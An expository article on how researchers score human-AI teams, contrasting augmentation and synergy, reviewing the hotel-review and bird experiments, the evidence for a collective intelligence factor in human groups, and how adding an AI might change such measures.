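# Measuring the collective intelligence of human-AI teams

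## What does it mean to score a human and an AI as one team?

A human-AI team is one or more people working on a task with an AI system, such as a radiologist who reads a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis or a student who drafts an essay with a chatbot. Researchers in psychology, management and computer science measure how well such teams perform. Some also ask whether a team has a general ability that carries over from one task to the next, as psychologists think a person does. They call that ability collective intelligence, a term from the study of human groups.

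Most tests of AI measure how well a model performs without a person. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the results, so researchers can use it to compare systems. The score is typically the share of tasks the model gets right. If people are involved at all, they supply a human score for the model to beat. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) describe the field's convention of considering a problem solved once the best system, working by itself, surpasses the human baseline.

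*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a current and demanding example. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them freelance jobs, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent, a model that can operate software and work through many steps unaided, receives the written brief and input files and does the project. Human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, lists 41.3% for that model and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

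Some of that rise may come from the software around the models. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index's mid-2026 round, the testers had by then added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. A human colleague might otherwise do that job, but none takes part in the test, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require interaction with people. The 41.3% therefore doesn't measure how well a freelancer would do with Claude Fable 5.2. The freelancer might repair most of the failed projects, or might miss their flaws and send them to the client.

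### Three scores and two differences

To score a human and an AI as one team, a researcher needs three scores on the same tasks, under the same marking rule. The solo human score is how well people do without AI. The AI-alone score is how well the model does without a person, which is what the Remote Labor Index and other ordinary benchmarks report. The joint score is how well a person and an AI do working together.

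A joint score measures a human and an AI working together under a particular procedure, and a different procedure could give a different score. In most of the research, the AI gives its input and the human makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found this arrangement in more than 95% of the human-AI systems.

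Two differences between the scores matter for everything that follows:

- Augmentation = joint score − solo human score
- Synergy = joint score − the better of the solo human and AI-alone scores

Synergy and augmentation here are the sizes of differences in performance, so either can be negative. Vaccaro and colleagues instead define both as yes-or-no conditions, with synergy existing only if the pair outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. Synergy can never exceed augmentation, because it compares the pair with the better of the human and the AI, while augmentation compares it with the human alone.

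Which of the two a researcher reports depends on the alternative. If the choice is between a person with AI and a person without it, augmentation is the relevant figure. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI teams assume the team should beat both members, since otherwise one could simply use the better member alone. Checking that assumption requires the AI-alone score, and experimenters often leave it out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 of them came with an AI-alone score. (On average, the pairs beat people working alone and fell short of the better member.)

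### The hotel reviews

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two measures with a task in which people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Augmentation, the gain over people alone, was 14 points, while synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, was minus 4. A manager who compared only people with and without the AI would call the tool a success and miss that the AI was more accurate alone.

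The figures come from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), in which Cabrera, Perer and Hong split online workers into three groups of 23 or 24. Each person labelled 30 reviews as truthful or deceptive, a task on which random guessing would score about 50%. One group worked unaided, another saw an AI's answer beside each review, and the third saw the AI's answers and short notes on where the AI tended to fail.

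The researchers used no real AI. They wrote the mock answers themselves and made 22 of every 30 correct, which is where the 73% comes from, but told participants that the system was 90% accurate. They also placed 7 of the 8 errors among ten reviews that were either very short or full of exclamation marks, and the notes flagged exactly those ten.

The 69% almost certainly belongs to the group that saw the notes. The paper's text does not give that number, and it gives 56% for the unaided group where the later review has 55%. But it reports a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 22 points for how much the group with notes outscored the unaided group. The middle of that interval is 14 points, which is the difference between 55 and 69. The group that saw only the AI's answers did not score significantly higher than the unaided group. So the 14 points measure what people gained from the AI's answers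 and the warning notes together. They are also a difference between the averages of two separate groups, and no one in the study took the test both ways.

Participants could have scored much higher by using the notes. When there are only two possible answers, reversing the answers of an AI that is right 20% of the time makes them right 80% of the time. A participant who accepted the AI's answer on the twenty unflagged reviews and reversed it on the ten flagged ones would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, a synergy of about 13 points. But accuracy on the flagged reviews did not differ significantly between the three groups, though with so few people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect. The improvement came from the unflagged reviews, where people with AI help did better than people without it. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants who knew the AI was probably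 wrong still did not know whether to override it.

The same experimenters repeated the design with photographs of birds, keeping the mock accuracy the same, and the pair did better than either member alone. The table compares these two cases with an experiment by Lai and colleagues (2022), which Vaccaro and colleagues also describe, in which people edited AI-drafted summaries.

| Task | Solo human | AI alone | Joint | Augmentation | Synergy |
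|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Writing summaries (marks out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Augmentation was larger for the hotel reviews than for the birds, although the pair outperformed its better member only on the birds. People who perform poorly alone can improve a lot with a stronger partner, even if they use it badly.

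### Effect sizes, latent traits and process loss

The last row of the table is in marks out of seven and the others are in percentages, so nobody can average them as they stand. Researchers who combine many experiments in a meta-analysis get round this with a standardised effect size, which expresses each difference in units of the spread between participants. The one that matters here is Hedges' g:

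g = c × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average score of the human-AI pairs, and M₂ is the average of the baseline, which is people alone for augmentation and the better performer for synergy. s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores scatter around their group's average, and c is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the ratio. If individual scores on the hotel reviews had a standard deviation of 14 points, a 14-point gain would give a g of about 1; with a standard deviation of 28 points, it would give about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A negative g means that the pairs did worse than the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in *AutoAnalysis* that, even after this conversion, equal effect sizes for speed and accuracy may not matter equally to someone making a practical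 decision.

A latent trait is a quantity, such as mathematical ability, that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from a pattern of results. The percentage of questions a person answers correctly is a poor measure of ability, because it also depends on how hard the questions were. In 1960 the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published a simple model that separates ability from difficulty. In Rasch's model, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the person has an even chance; when ability is two units higher, the chance is about 88%. Fitting the model to many people's answers yields estimates of every θ and b together, so researchers can compare people who answered different questions. Researchers usually judge whether the estimated trait is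 useful by checking whether it predicts performance on tasks outside the test. General intelligence in individuals, or the g factor (unrelated to Hedges' g), is a latent trait, and so is the c factor that some researchers propose for groups.

The idea of process loss comes from research on human groups. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner argued that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus the losses due to faulty process. Potential productivity is what the group would achieve if it made the best use of its members' abilities. Some losses are failures of coordination, as when people pulling a rope pull at different moments, and some are failures of motivation, as when they ease off because others are pulling. Potential productivity depends on the task. For the rope, it is the sum of everyone's strength. For a puzzle that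 one member can solve for the group, it is at least the level of the best member. Judging a hotel review is more like the puzzle. A pair that followed the AI every time would have scored 73%, so the pairs, which scored 69%, lost at least four percentage points in combining two opinions. A careful reader of the notes could have scored 87%, and measured against that, the pairs lost eighteen points.

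### Which score to use

A hospital or law firm choosing an AI system for its staff needs to know which score predicts the results the staff will get. AI-alone scores are cheap and plentiful, and Kulveit and colleagues would keep them for screening a system's basic capabilities. But they argue that these scores measure something different from tests of teams. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which maximizing an AI's standalone accuracy could make the team less useful, because people struggled to predict how the more complex model would behave. A high AI-alone score on one set of tasks also doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, even though two of them were at the top of the group's own index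 of AI capabilities. Joint scores come closer to measuring how the system would perform with the hospital's or firm's staff. However, they are slow and expensive to collect, and a score from online workers sorting hotel reviews may not carry over to radiologists.

The other practical question arises when the person is there to catch the AI's errors. Law or safety may forbid running the system unattended, and then knowing that the AI would do better alone doesn't help. Vaccaro and colleagues consider augmentation an appropriate measure in such settings. They add that a person can be worth including even when the AI is more accurate on average, if the person prevents some of the rare errors that do the most harm. Average accuracy counts those errors the same as trivial ones.

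Even where all errors do equal harm, a joint score is a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors the person catches. A pair's score equals the number of answers the AI had right, plus the AI errors the person corrected, minus the right answers the person spoiled. In the hotel experiment, the AI had 22 right out of 30, and the average participant's 69% is a little under 21. The average participant therefore spoiled about one more answer than they corrected. That could describe someone who corrected nothing and overruled one right answer, or someone who caught five of the AI's eight errors and overruled six right answers. Both would have the same joint score, but the second person is a much better safeguard wherever a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

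## Do human groups have a general intelligence of their own?

A joint score measures performance on one task. A pair that is good at spotting fake hotel reviews may be poor at drafting contracts, and its score on the first task does little to predict its score on the second unless both tasks depend on some more general ability. In 1904 Charles Spearman documented that individuals who are good at one kind of mental task are usually good at other kinds too, even very different ones. The g factor is a statistical summary of that tendency. An intelligence test can estimate a person's g in an hour or less, and the estimate predicts school grades, success in many occupations and life expectancy.

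Most researchers who studied groups did not expect them to have a general intelligence. They thought performance depended on the situation, so a team could excel at writing intelligence reports and still be hopeless at solving a hard equation. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) challenged that view in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* by giving groups the equivalent of an intelligence test. The c factor is their estimate of a group's collective intelligence.

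### The 2010 experiments

The research consisted of two studies with a total of 699 people. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three and tested each person's intelligence individually. Each group then worked together for up to five hours. Its members brainstormed uses for a brick, solved Raven's matrices (puzzles with a missing piece in a visual pattern), made a joint moral judgment, planned a shopping trip with one shared car, and typed a difficult text into a shared document under time pressure. The researchers chose these five tasks for variety, drawing on a taxonomy by the psychologist Joseph McGrath that divides group work into generating, choosing, negotiating and executing.

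They then correlated the groups' scores on each task with their scores on every other. A correlation, r, is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when neither helps to predict the other, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Five tasks make ten pairs:

| | Brainstorming | Matrices | Moral judgment | Shopping trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | .30 | | | |
| Moral judgment | .12 | .27 | | |
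| Shopping trip | .21 | .38 | .18 | |
| Typing | .13 | .50 | .25 | .43 |

All ten correlations are positive, and their average is .28. A group that did well on one task tended to do somewhat better than average on the others.

The next step was factor analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between groups. The best combination, called the first factor, accounted for 43% of the variance, and the next best for 18%. In individual intelligence tests, the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50%. Its weights combine a group's five results into a single c score. In this study, the c score correlated much more strongly with the matrices (.86) and typing (.80) than with brainstorming (.38).

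To test whether c predicted performance beyond these five tasks, the researchers had each group play checkers against a computer as a separate, more complex criterion task. The groups' c scores correlated at .52 with their checkers results. The correlations for members' average intelligence (.18) and the most intelligent member's score (.13) were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Scores on the typing task alone correlated at .44 with checkers results, so the other four tasks added less to the prediction than one might expect.

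The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and a wider range of tasks. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variance and the second for 20%. The criterion task this time was an architectural exercise, in which groups had half an hour to design and build a house, garage and pool from limited materials under strict building rules. When 63 people did the exercise alone, their intelligence predicted their performance (r = .33). Among groups, the members' average intelligence was a weaker predictor of performance (r = .18, again not significant), while c had a correlation of .28 with it. After controlling for group size and the members' intelligence, Woolley and colleagues estimated c's standardised effect at .36.

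Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one score accounts for in another, so c accounted for 27% of the variance between groups at checkers and 8% at the building exercise. Chance could explain much of this gap, because with only 40 groups, the 95% confidence interval around the checkers correlation of .52 runs from about .25 to .72. The small sample also weakens the claim about members' intelligence. In the first study, members' intelligence had a correlation of .19 with c, which the researchers reported as not significant, but the interval runs from about −.13 to .47, so the study couldn't rule out a substantial link. When the researchers combined the two studies, they found small correlations with c, .15 for the average member's intelligence and .19 for the most intelligent member's.

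### Where the 43% comes from

The first factor's share of the variance depends almost entirely on how many tasks the battery has and how strongly they correlate. Suppose that k tasks all correlate with one another at r, and put each task's scores on a scale with a variance of 1, so that the total variance is k. The best single combination then gives every task the same weight, and its variance is 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing by the total gives:

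share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tasks all correlate at .27, the first component explains (1 + 4 × .27) / 5, or 42%, of the variance. It would still explain 20% if the tasks were uncorrelated, since each task supplies a fifth of the variance. Real correlations are unequal, which raises the share slightly, so an average correlation of .28 gave 43% in the first study.

The formula can also be written as r + (1 − r)/k. The first term is what the tasks share, and the second is what is specific to individual tasks, including measurement error, which a short battery doesn't average away. At r = .27 and k = 5, about 27 of the 42 percentage points come from the first term and 15 from the second. Woolley and colleagues also ran a version of the analysis that excludes the task-specific part, and the first factor's share dropped to 31% in the first study and 35% in the second.

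This makes the usual benchmark of 30 to 50% a weak test. Three uncorrelated tasks would meet it, with 33%. Five tasks that correlate at .27 reach 42%, but ten tasks would have to correlate at about .36 to reach the same figure. A comparison with individual intelligence tests therefore means little unless the batteries are about the same length.

The c factor was still larger than chance would be expected to produce. Even unrelated tasks correlate a little by accident in a finite sample, so the researchers calculated how much variance a first factor had to explain to exceed chance. The threshold was 1.38 tasks' worth of variance, or 28% of the total for five tasks. Their first factor explained about 2.2 tasks' worth, and no second factor exceeded chance.

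Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, later pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor. According to Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, the average correlation between tasks was .27 and the factor explained 44% of the variance on average. As the formula shows, these two figures largely express the same finding. Rowe and colleagues also object that the meta-analysis covered only studies by Riedl's team, about half of them published, and left out other researchers' published tests.

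A wider search nevertheless confirmed that groups' scores on different tasks tend to correlate positively. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collected 171 correlations between group tasks from 12 samples, including critics' samples, and 163 were positive. Most of the very low or negative correlations came from a single line of research.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Of the 19 samples in the same review, 12 involved Woolley or her co-authors, and all of their attempts to reproduce the c factor succeeded. The other seven came from three separate lines of research, and every attempt there failed wholly or in part.

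"Failed in part" describes a range of results. Some of the independent researchers did find a large first factor but disagreed about what it was. The studies were also too small to settle much. If the true correlation between c and a criterion task is .26, a study of 40 groups has only a 37% chance of detecting it. By the reviewers' count, about 80% of the studies had too few groups to detect the correlations they tested for. A failure to replicate in a study that small is weak evidence against c, and any correlation such a study does detect may be an overestimate.

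Barlow and Dennis reported one of the clearer failures to find a single general factor. They studied 86 groups that communicated online by text and found two dominant factors. The first accounted for 42% of the variance, nearly the same as in 2010, but they used only three tasks, so by the formula the average correlation was at most .13. Three tasks also give little basis for rejecting a general factor, and Rowe and colleagues doubted that these three (a brainstorm, a college admissions decision and a shopping plan) were reliable measures of group ability.

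Text communication probably wasn't the reason for the failure. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 68 groups of four to work face to face or through text chat, and gave them a larger battery of tasks. A single factor dominated in both conditions, explaining 49% of the variance face to face and 41% online. The second factor explained less than half as much.

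Credé and Howardson criticised the statistics instead. They reanalysed six samples with 487 groups and concluded that a general factor couldn't explain substantial variation across a wide range of group tasks. Some of the correlations were close to zero or negative, and the batteries had low internal consistency, meaning that their tasks were too weakly correlated to measure one thing. In the first 2010 study, for example, five tasks correlated at .28, which gives a Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, of about .66, where 1 would mean that all the tasks measured the same quantity without error. They also used simulations to argue that differences between individual members could produce most of what looked like a common factor at the group level.

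According to Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022), in *Collective intelligence in teams*, the factor's proponents replied that the critics had misinterpreted how the tasks were scored, and that the simulation rested on assumptions most of the actual tasks did not meet. Rowe and colleagues, reviewers who are themselves sceptical of c, provide another answer to the complaint about low correlations. They calculated that c accounted for an average of 30% of the variance in a task across eight samples, well below the 50% that some statisticians recommend. But g also accounted for 30% when 85 people in one of the studies took a standard individual intelligence test, so anyone who rejects c on that ground would have to reject g in the same data.

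### One ability or several?

A large first factor doesn't prove that there is only one factor. Rowe and colleagues gave 85 Australian university students in 29 groups two vocabulary tests, a set of matrices, a brainstorming problem, and a test of memory and attention based on a short film. The first factor accounted for 41% of the variance and every correlation was positive, so the results met the 2010 criteria, but a model with two factors fitted better. The researchers linked the two factors to a distinction from research on individuals between crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge) and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems).

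With 29 groups and five tasks, the study is weak evidence for choosing between one factor and two. The battery also included two vocabulary tests, which would probably cluster together in any sample. But the study does illustrate that the number of factors depends on which tasks the researcher chooses.

Graf-Drasch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from existing research. They separated tasks with a clear route to a correct answer (well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical problems) from ill-structured ones, such as planning, creative work and negotiation. A single c factor appeared only for the well-structured tasks. Performance on ill-structured tasks had several dimensions, depending on whether the groups were deciding, planning, creating or dealing with conflict. An earlier meta-analysis of 745 teams from 13 studies, *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence*,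 also favoured a structure more complex than one factor.

This finding is in tension with the original claim. The 2010 battery deliberately mixed the two kinds of task so that c would cover all group work. If c is a coherent factor only for problems with a right answer, it covers much less, and the tasks it still covers are those most like an individual intelligence test.

The proponents have since moved some way towards a more complex account. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the data from the 22 studies and found that a hierarchical model with three factors (collective memory, attention and reasoning) explained the results better than the plausible alternatives they tried. The model fit the data especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to develop ways of thinking together.

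A general factor can still sit above the three specific ones, just as g sits above more specific abilities in most current theories of individual intelligence. But with only three specific factors, a model that adds a general factor will normally fit the data exactly as well as one in which the three simply correlate, so researchers can't tell from the fit whether the general factor exists. To justify the general factor, researchers would need to show that it predicts performance on new tasks better than the specific factors do.

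### Is c more than the members' intelligence?

Bates and Gupta disputed the surprising 2010 claim that clever people don't necessarily make a clever group. In three studies with 26, 40 and 40 groups, in Britain and India, they found a general factor, c, but estimated that the members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. That would mean c mostly reflects individual intelligence.

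The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Bates and Gupta favoured problems that were already good measures of individual intelligence, such as filling in missing letters. One able member can solve such a problem for the whole group, as with Steiner's puzzle. Typing a document together or sharing a car depends more on coordination, so a high IQ may help less. Both teams may be right about the test batteries they used.

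Members' intelligence predicts group performance better in the wider literature than in studies of c. In the five samples that Rowe and colleagues reviewed for this relationship, average IQ correlated at .06 with performance on the criterion tasks (confidence interval −.08 to .20). Three earlier meta-analyses of group performance in general had found an average correlation of .28. The correlation between average IQ and c itself averaged .10 in studies by Woolley and her co-authors and .32 in independent studies.

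Random assignment may account for some of the low figures. When a researcher puts people into groups of three at random, a very able person usually ends up with two average ones. The spread of group averages is about 58% as wide as the spread of individuals (one divided by the square root of three). Because groups differ less in ability, ability is less useful for predicting their performance. In a workplace where strong recruits gather in the same department, members' intelligence could matter more than it does in the laboratory.

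### Social perceptiveness, turn-taking and the share of women

If members' intelligence explained so little of c, something else had to explain it. Woolley and colleagues found no link with several plausible candidates, including the group's cohesion, motivation and satisfaction. They found three that did correlate with c:

- The members' average social perceptiveness (r = .26). The researchers measured it with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which a person sees photographs of eyes and picks the word that best describes each person's mental state.
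- Unequal turn-taking (r = −.41). In groups that wore recording badges, c was lower where a few people did most of the talking.
- The share of women in the group (r = .23). Women scored higher on the Eyes test, and this seemed to account for most of the link.

When the researchers entered all three into one analysis, only social perceptiveness reached statistical significance, and only just (p = .05).

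The Eyes test is meant to measure theory of mind, the capacity to work out what someone else knows, feels or intends. If it measured only the reading of faces, it should be useless for groups whose members never see each other. Engel and colleagues therefore compared its predictive value in their two conditions. The average score correlated with c at .53 face to face and at .55 in the text-chat groups. They concluded that the test taps a deeper ability to reason about other minds, which people also need when they interpret a typed message. (Whether that ability helps a person work with an AI is a separate question, and a later section takes it up.)

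The Eyes test may also predict c partly because it measures vocabulary. Its answer options are words for complex mental states, and a person with a small vocabulary may recognise an expression without knowing which word fits it. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites research that the test mixes emotion perception with vocabulary and empathy, that its internal consistency is often low, and that many people score near the top. If vocabulary explains part of the result, the test should predict c just as well when groups communicate by text chat, which is what Engel and colleagues observed. Their experiment shows that the correlation doesn't depend on seeing faces, but it can't show which of the abilities in the test produces it.

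Other studies have found different versions of the effect, or none. In *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, a group's average social perceptiveness was almost unrelated to c, but the score of its least perceptive member predicted c well. That makes sense for tasks in which all members depend on one another, but it differs from what the 2010 study reported. Bates and Gupta found no significant effect of perceptiveness, turn-taking or the share of women. Rowe and colleagues found none for perceptiveness or turn-taking in their 29 groups. These null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because samples of 26 to 40 groups would usually miss a real correlation of .26.

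Riedl and colleagues studied many more groups and ranked the predictors of c differently. The strongest was the group's collaboration process, which they assessed by how well the group matched members' contributions to their skills, for example by leaving the typing to the best typist, and by how well members coordinated their work. Individual skill came next, followed by group composition, which includes the share of women and members' social perceptiveness. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work, described the collaboration process as about twice as important as individual skill for predicting c.

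This ranking revises the popular lesson of the 2010 paper, since members' individual skill now ranks above their social traits. Collaboration ranks first, but that result is harder to interpret. Members have their skills before the group starts, whereas researchers can observe collaboration only while the group is working. Good coordination may cause good results, or it may partly reflect that the group is already doing well. To find out, researchers would have to change how groups coordinate and see whether c rises.

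Almaatouq and colleagues (2023) identify a related weakness in research on group composition, which has focused far more on showing that particular effects exist than on comparing their sizes. A trait's effect on group performance can be real but too small to guide anyone putting a team together.

Blanchard and colleagues (2025) compared several of these influences in pairs working on well-structured tasks. Each person took a fluid reasoning test alone, and each pair took a parallel version together, along with tests of acquired knowledge and numerical ability. The researchers also measured confidence, because confident members tend to have more influence on joint decisions. They predicted that individual intelligence and confidence would matter and that social perceptiveness and equal turn-taking would not. The paper's subtitle summarizes the result as "mix equal parts cognitive ability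 and confidence plus a pinch of social sensitivity".

The result supports the view that members' intelligence matters a great deal when problems have right answers, although the design made that outcome likely because individuals and pairs took versions of the same reasoning test. Of these studies, the study is still the closest to the usual human-AI arrangement of two partners and a question with a correct answer, so the role of confidence also deserves attention. A pair will do well if its more confident partner is usually right, but it may do worse than its better member alone if that partner is often wrong.

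### Predicting performance outside the battery

Psychologists take g seriously mainly because it predicts outcomes outside the test. By that standard, the evidence for c is positive but modest. In their 2021 review, Rowe and colleagues combined nine correlations between c and a criterion task and found an average of .26 (95% confidence interval .10 to .40), half the correlation in the checkers experiment. All but one of the nine came from Woolley and her collaborators, so replications by critics don't explain the lower average. The one independent estimate, from 29 groups ranking survival equipment for a journey across the moon, was .10.

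The individual correlations also varied widely around the average, from −.15 to .58, far more than chance would produce. The lowest came from the largest sample, 248 teams playing the video game League of Legends, where the criterion was how much a team's learning behaviour improved over six months. However, the same study found that c predicted the teams' later performance in the game. The correlation was .25 for student projects and .11 for graded presentations. A c score evidently predicts some outcomes much better than others, and nobody has yet shown how to tell in advance which outcomes it will predict well.

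A correlation of .26 has some practical use. If c scores and criterion-task scores both follow a bell curve, a manager who chooses the group with the higher c score from a pair will pick the one that does better on the criterion task about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the first study's correlation of .52, the figure would be 67%. The manager might do equally well with other information. Average member IQ correlated at .28 with group performance in the older meta-analyses. LePine and colleagues, in a meta-analysis of 138 studies, combined measures of how well teams plan, coordinate and handle conflict into a single teamwork factor, which correlated at .27 with team performance.

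That teamwork factor raises doubt about whether c should be called intelligence. Groups whose members divide work sensibly and listen to each other will tend to do somewhat better at most things, so their scores will correlate across tasks even if the group has no intelligence of its own. Rowe and colleagues consider the case against a general factor unproven, but they advise organisations not to rely on c until independent teams have replicated it and shown that it adds to what individual intelligence tests predict.

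The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one made in 2010. Groups that do well on one task tend to do somewhat better on others, and a varied battery of tasks captures some of that tendency. Whether the tendency is distinct from the members' own abilities remains open, and the answer seems to depend on the tasks. The correlation between tasks is about .27, so a group's result on one task accounts for only about 7% of the differences between groups on another. Anyone scoring teams therefore learns very little from one task about how a team will do on the next.

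## What changes when an AI joins a human group?

An AI member could raise or lower the correlation between a group's results on different tasks. No published study appears to have extracted a c factor from groups of people and AI, or from groups of AI agents alone. To do so, researchers would need a varied battery of tasks, as in the work on human groups, but experiments with human-AI groups have so far used only one to three kinds of task.

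Researchers who study AI-only groups use "collective intelligence" for other quantities. A survey, *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023), describes work that scores a group of agents by its average reward across a set of test environments. This average is high whenever the agents are strong, even if success on one task doesn't predict success on another. In *Superminds Test* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues require the group to beat its best member, which amounts to positive synergy. They posted test problems on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. On hard reasoning problems, the network did worse than a single leading model. Li and colleagues attribute this to sparse interaction, since most posts in their simpler tests drew no reply. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares a group with the same agents working apart, and gives both the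 same budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) so that the group can't win just by doing more computation.

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, score the individual model instead. They put 19 models into small teams with a scripted teammate who causes trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or by getting upset and withholding a key fact. The 240 tasks cover eight aspects of teamwork, and only tasks that the model can solve alone count towards its score. Models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. Models that did well on one aspect didn't always do well on the others. Nemotron 3 Ultra had the highest score for handling conflict, 53%, but scored 0% for taking initiative. The scoring rule for conflict rewards firmness, which may explain part of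 this gap. The other teammates were also AI models, so these scores can't show how well a group that includes people would perform.

### Would a c factor mean the same thing with an AI in the group?

The method may not work for groups that include an AI. The reasons below are based on how factor analysis works, and no experiment has tested them.

Factor analysis depends on differences between groups, and giving every team the same model means that one member no longer varies. This can lower the correlations between tasks, because the real differences between groups shrink while measurement error doesn't. If both shrank in proportion, the correlations would stay the same. With the average correlation of .27 found in human groups, about 27% of a task's variance is common to all the tasks. If a shared AI halves the spread of this common part, its variance falls to a quarter, or about .07. If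 the other .73 stays the same, the tasks correlate at only about .085. The first factor in a five-task battery would then explain 27% of the variance, just below the 28% that Woolley and colleagues needed to rule out chance in 2010. This is a pessimistic case, since some of the .73 comes from people's skill at particular tasks, which a shared AI would probably even out too.

The same model may also contribute different things to different teams. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 1,258 people each create online ads with an AI agent, and used the agent's prompt to set it randomly high or low on each of five personality traits. The effect of these traits depended on the human partner. Extraverted people who worked with a conscientious agent made ads that raters scored 0.39 standard deviations lower. Judging from the chat logs, the agent may have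 pushed back slightly less in these pairings. Teams that use the same model can therefore differ in how well the person and the AI fit together. But Ju and Aral varied the agent's prompt. If a test gave every team an identical agent, differences in fit could come only from the people.

An AI that is good at everything could also create correlations that have nothing to do with cooperation. Imagine that each team takes a share u of its answers from the AI and does the rest itself. If hⱼ is the team's own score on task j and aⱼ is the AI's, then

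joint score on task j = (1 − u)hⱼ + u·aⱼ

Suppose that the teams' own scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated from one task to the next, so the people have no general ability. Suppose also that the AI beats the average team by 30 points on every task, and that the teams are spread evenly from those that never use it to those that always do. Joint scores on any two tasks would correlate at about .69, and the first factor in a five-task battery would explain 75% of the variance. Even if the AI were only 10 points better, the correlation would be .20, not far below the .27 in human groups.

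In this example, the teams that copy every AI answer get the highest c scores, and their joint score is the AI-alone score. Using a strong partner is arguably part of a group's intelligence, and Riedl and colleagues found that the best predictor of c was a collaboration process that includes matching work to members' skills. But to tell good judgement from copying, a researcher would need to record how much each team used the AI and include some tasks on which the AI is worse than people. Heavy use would lower scores on those tasks, so their correlation with the other tasks could turn negative.

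Giving the teams different models would restore some of the missing variation, but a team with a stronger model would tend to do better at everything, so the resulting factor might mostly reflect which model each team had. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' results on ten benchmarks. This implies that the benchmarks correlate at roughly .75, nearly three times the figure for tasks in human groups.

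A team's score would also become out of date when the supplier replaced the model. A new version could be much better at some tasks, which would help the teams that rely on it most and might reverse the teams' ranking. Research takes longer to publish than new models take to appear. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The Cybernetic Teammate* with GPT-4 in mid-2024 and published it in June 2026. By that November, Wu and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra. Any part of a team's score that comes from the people might still hold after the model changes, but a single score for the whole team doesn't show how large that part is.

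### Looking for collective intelligence in what the team does

A theoretical framework from October 2026 deals with long-lived teams in organisations, in which people and AI systems work together repeatedly and the team's past work can affect what the AI does next. It treats collective intelligence much as Woolley and colleagues did, but requires researchers to state which range of tasks they mean and check that range empirically. It also distinguishes between what the team consists of, how it functions, and its collective intelligence. Its central rule is that a feature built into the AI is not in itself evidence that the team has the corresponding ability.

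Kommol and colleagues found three factors in human groups, one of which was collective memory. Suppose a company gives its project teams an assistant that stores every past document. Under the framework's rule, a researcher could credit these teams with good collective memory only after showing that members know what the assistant has stored, retrieve it when it matters and use it in their work. Under the same rule, no one could infer a human-AI team's quality from its model's score as a teammate. The framework sets a standard of proof but has no data of its own to show that any team meets it.

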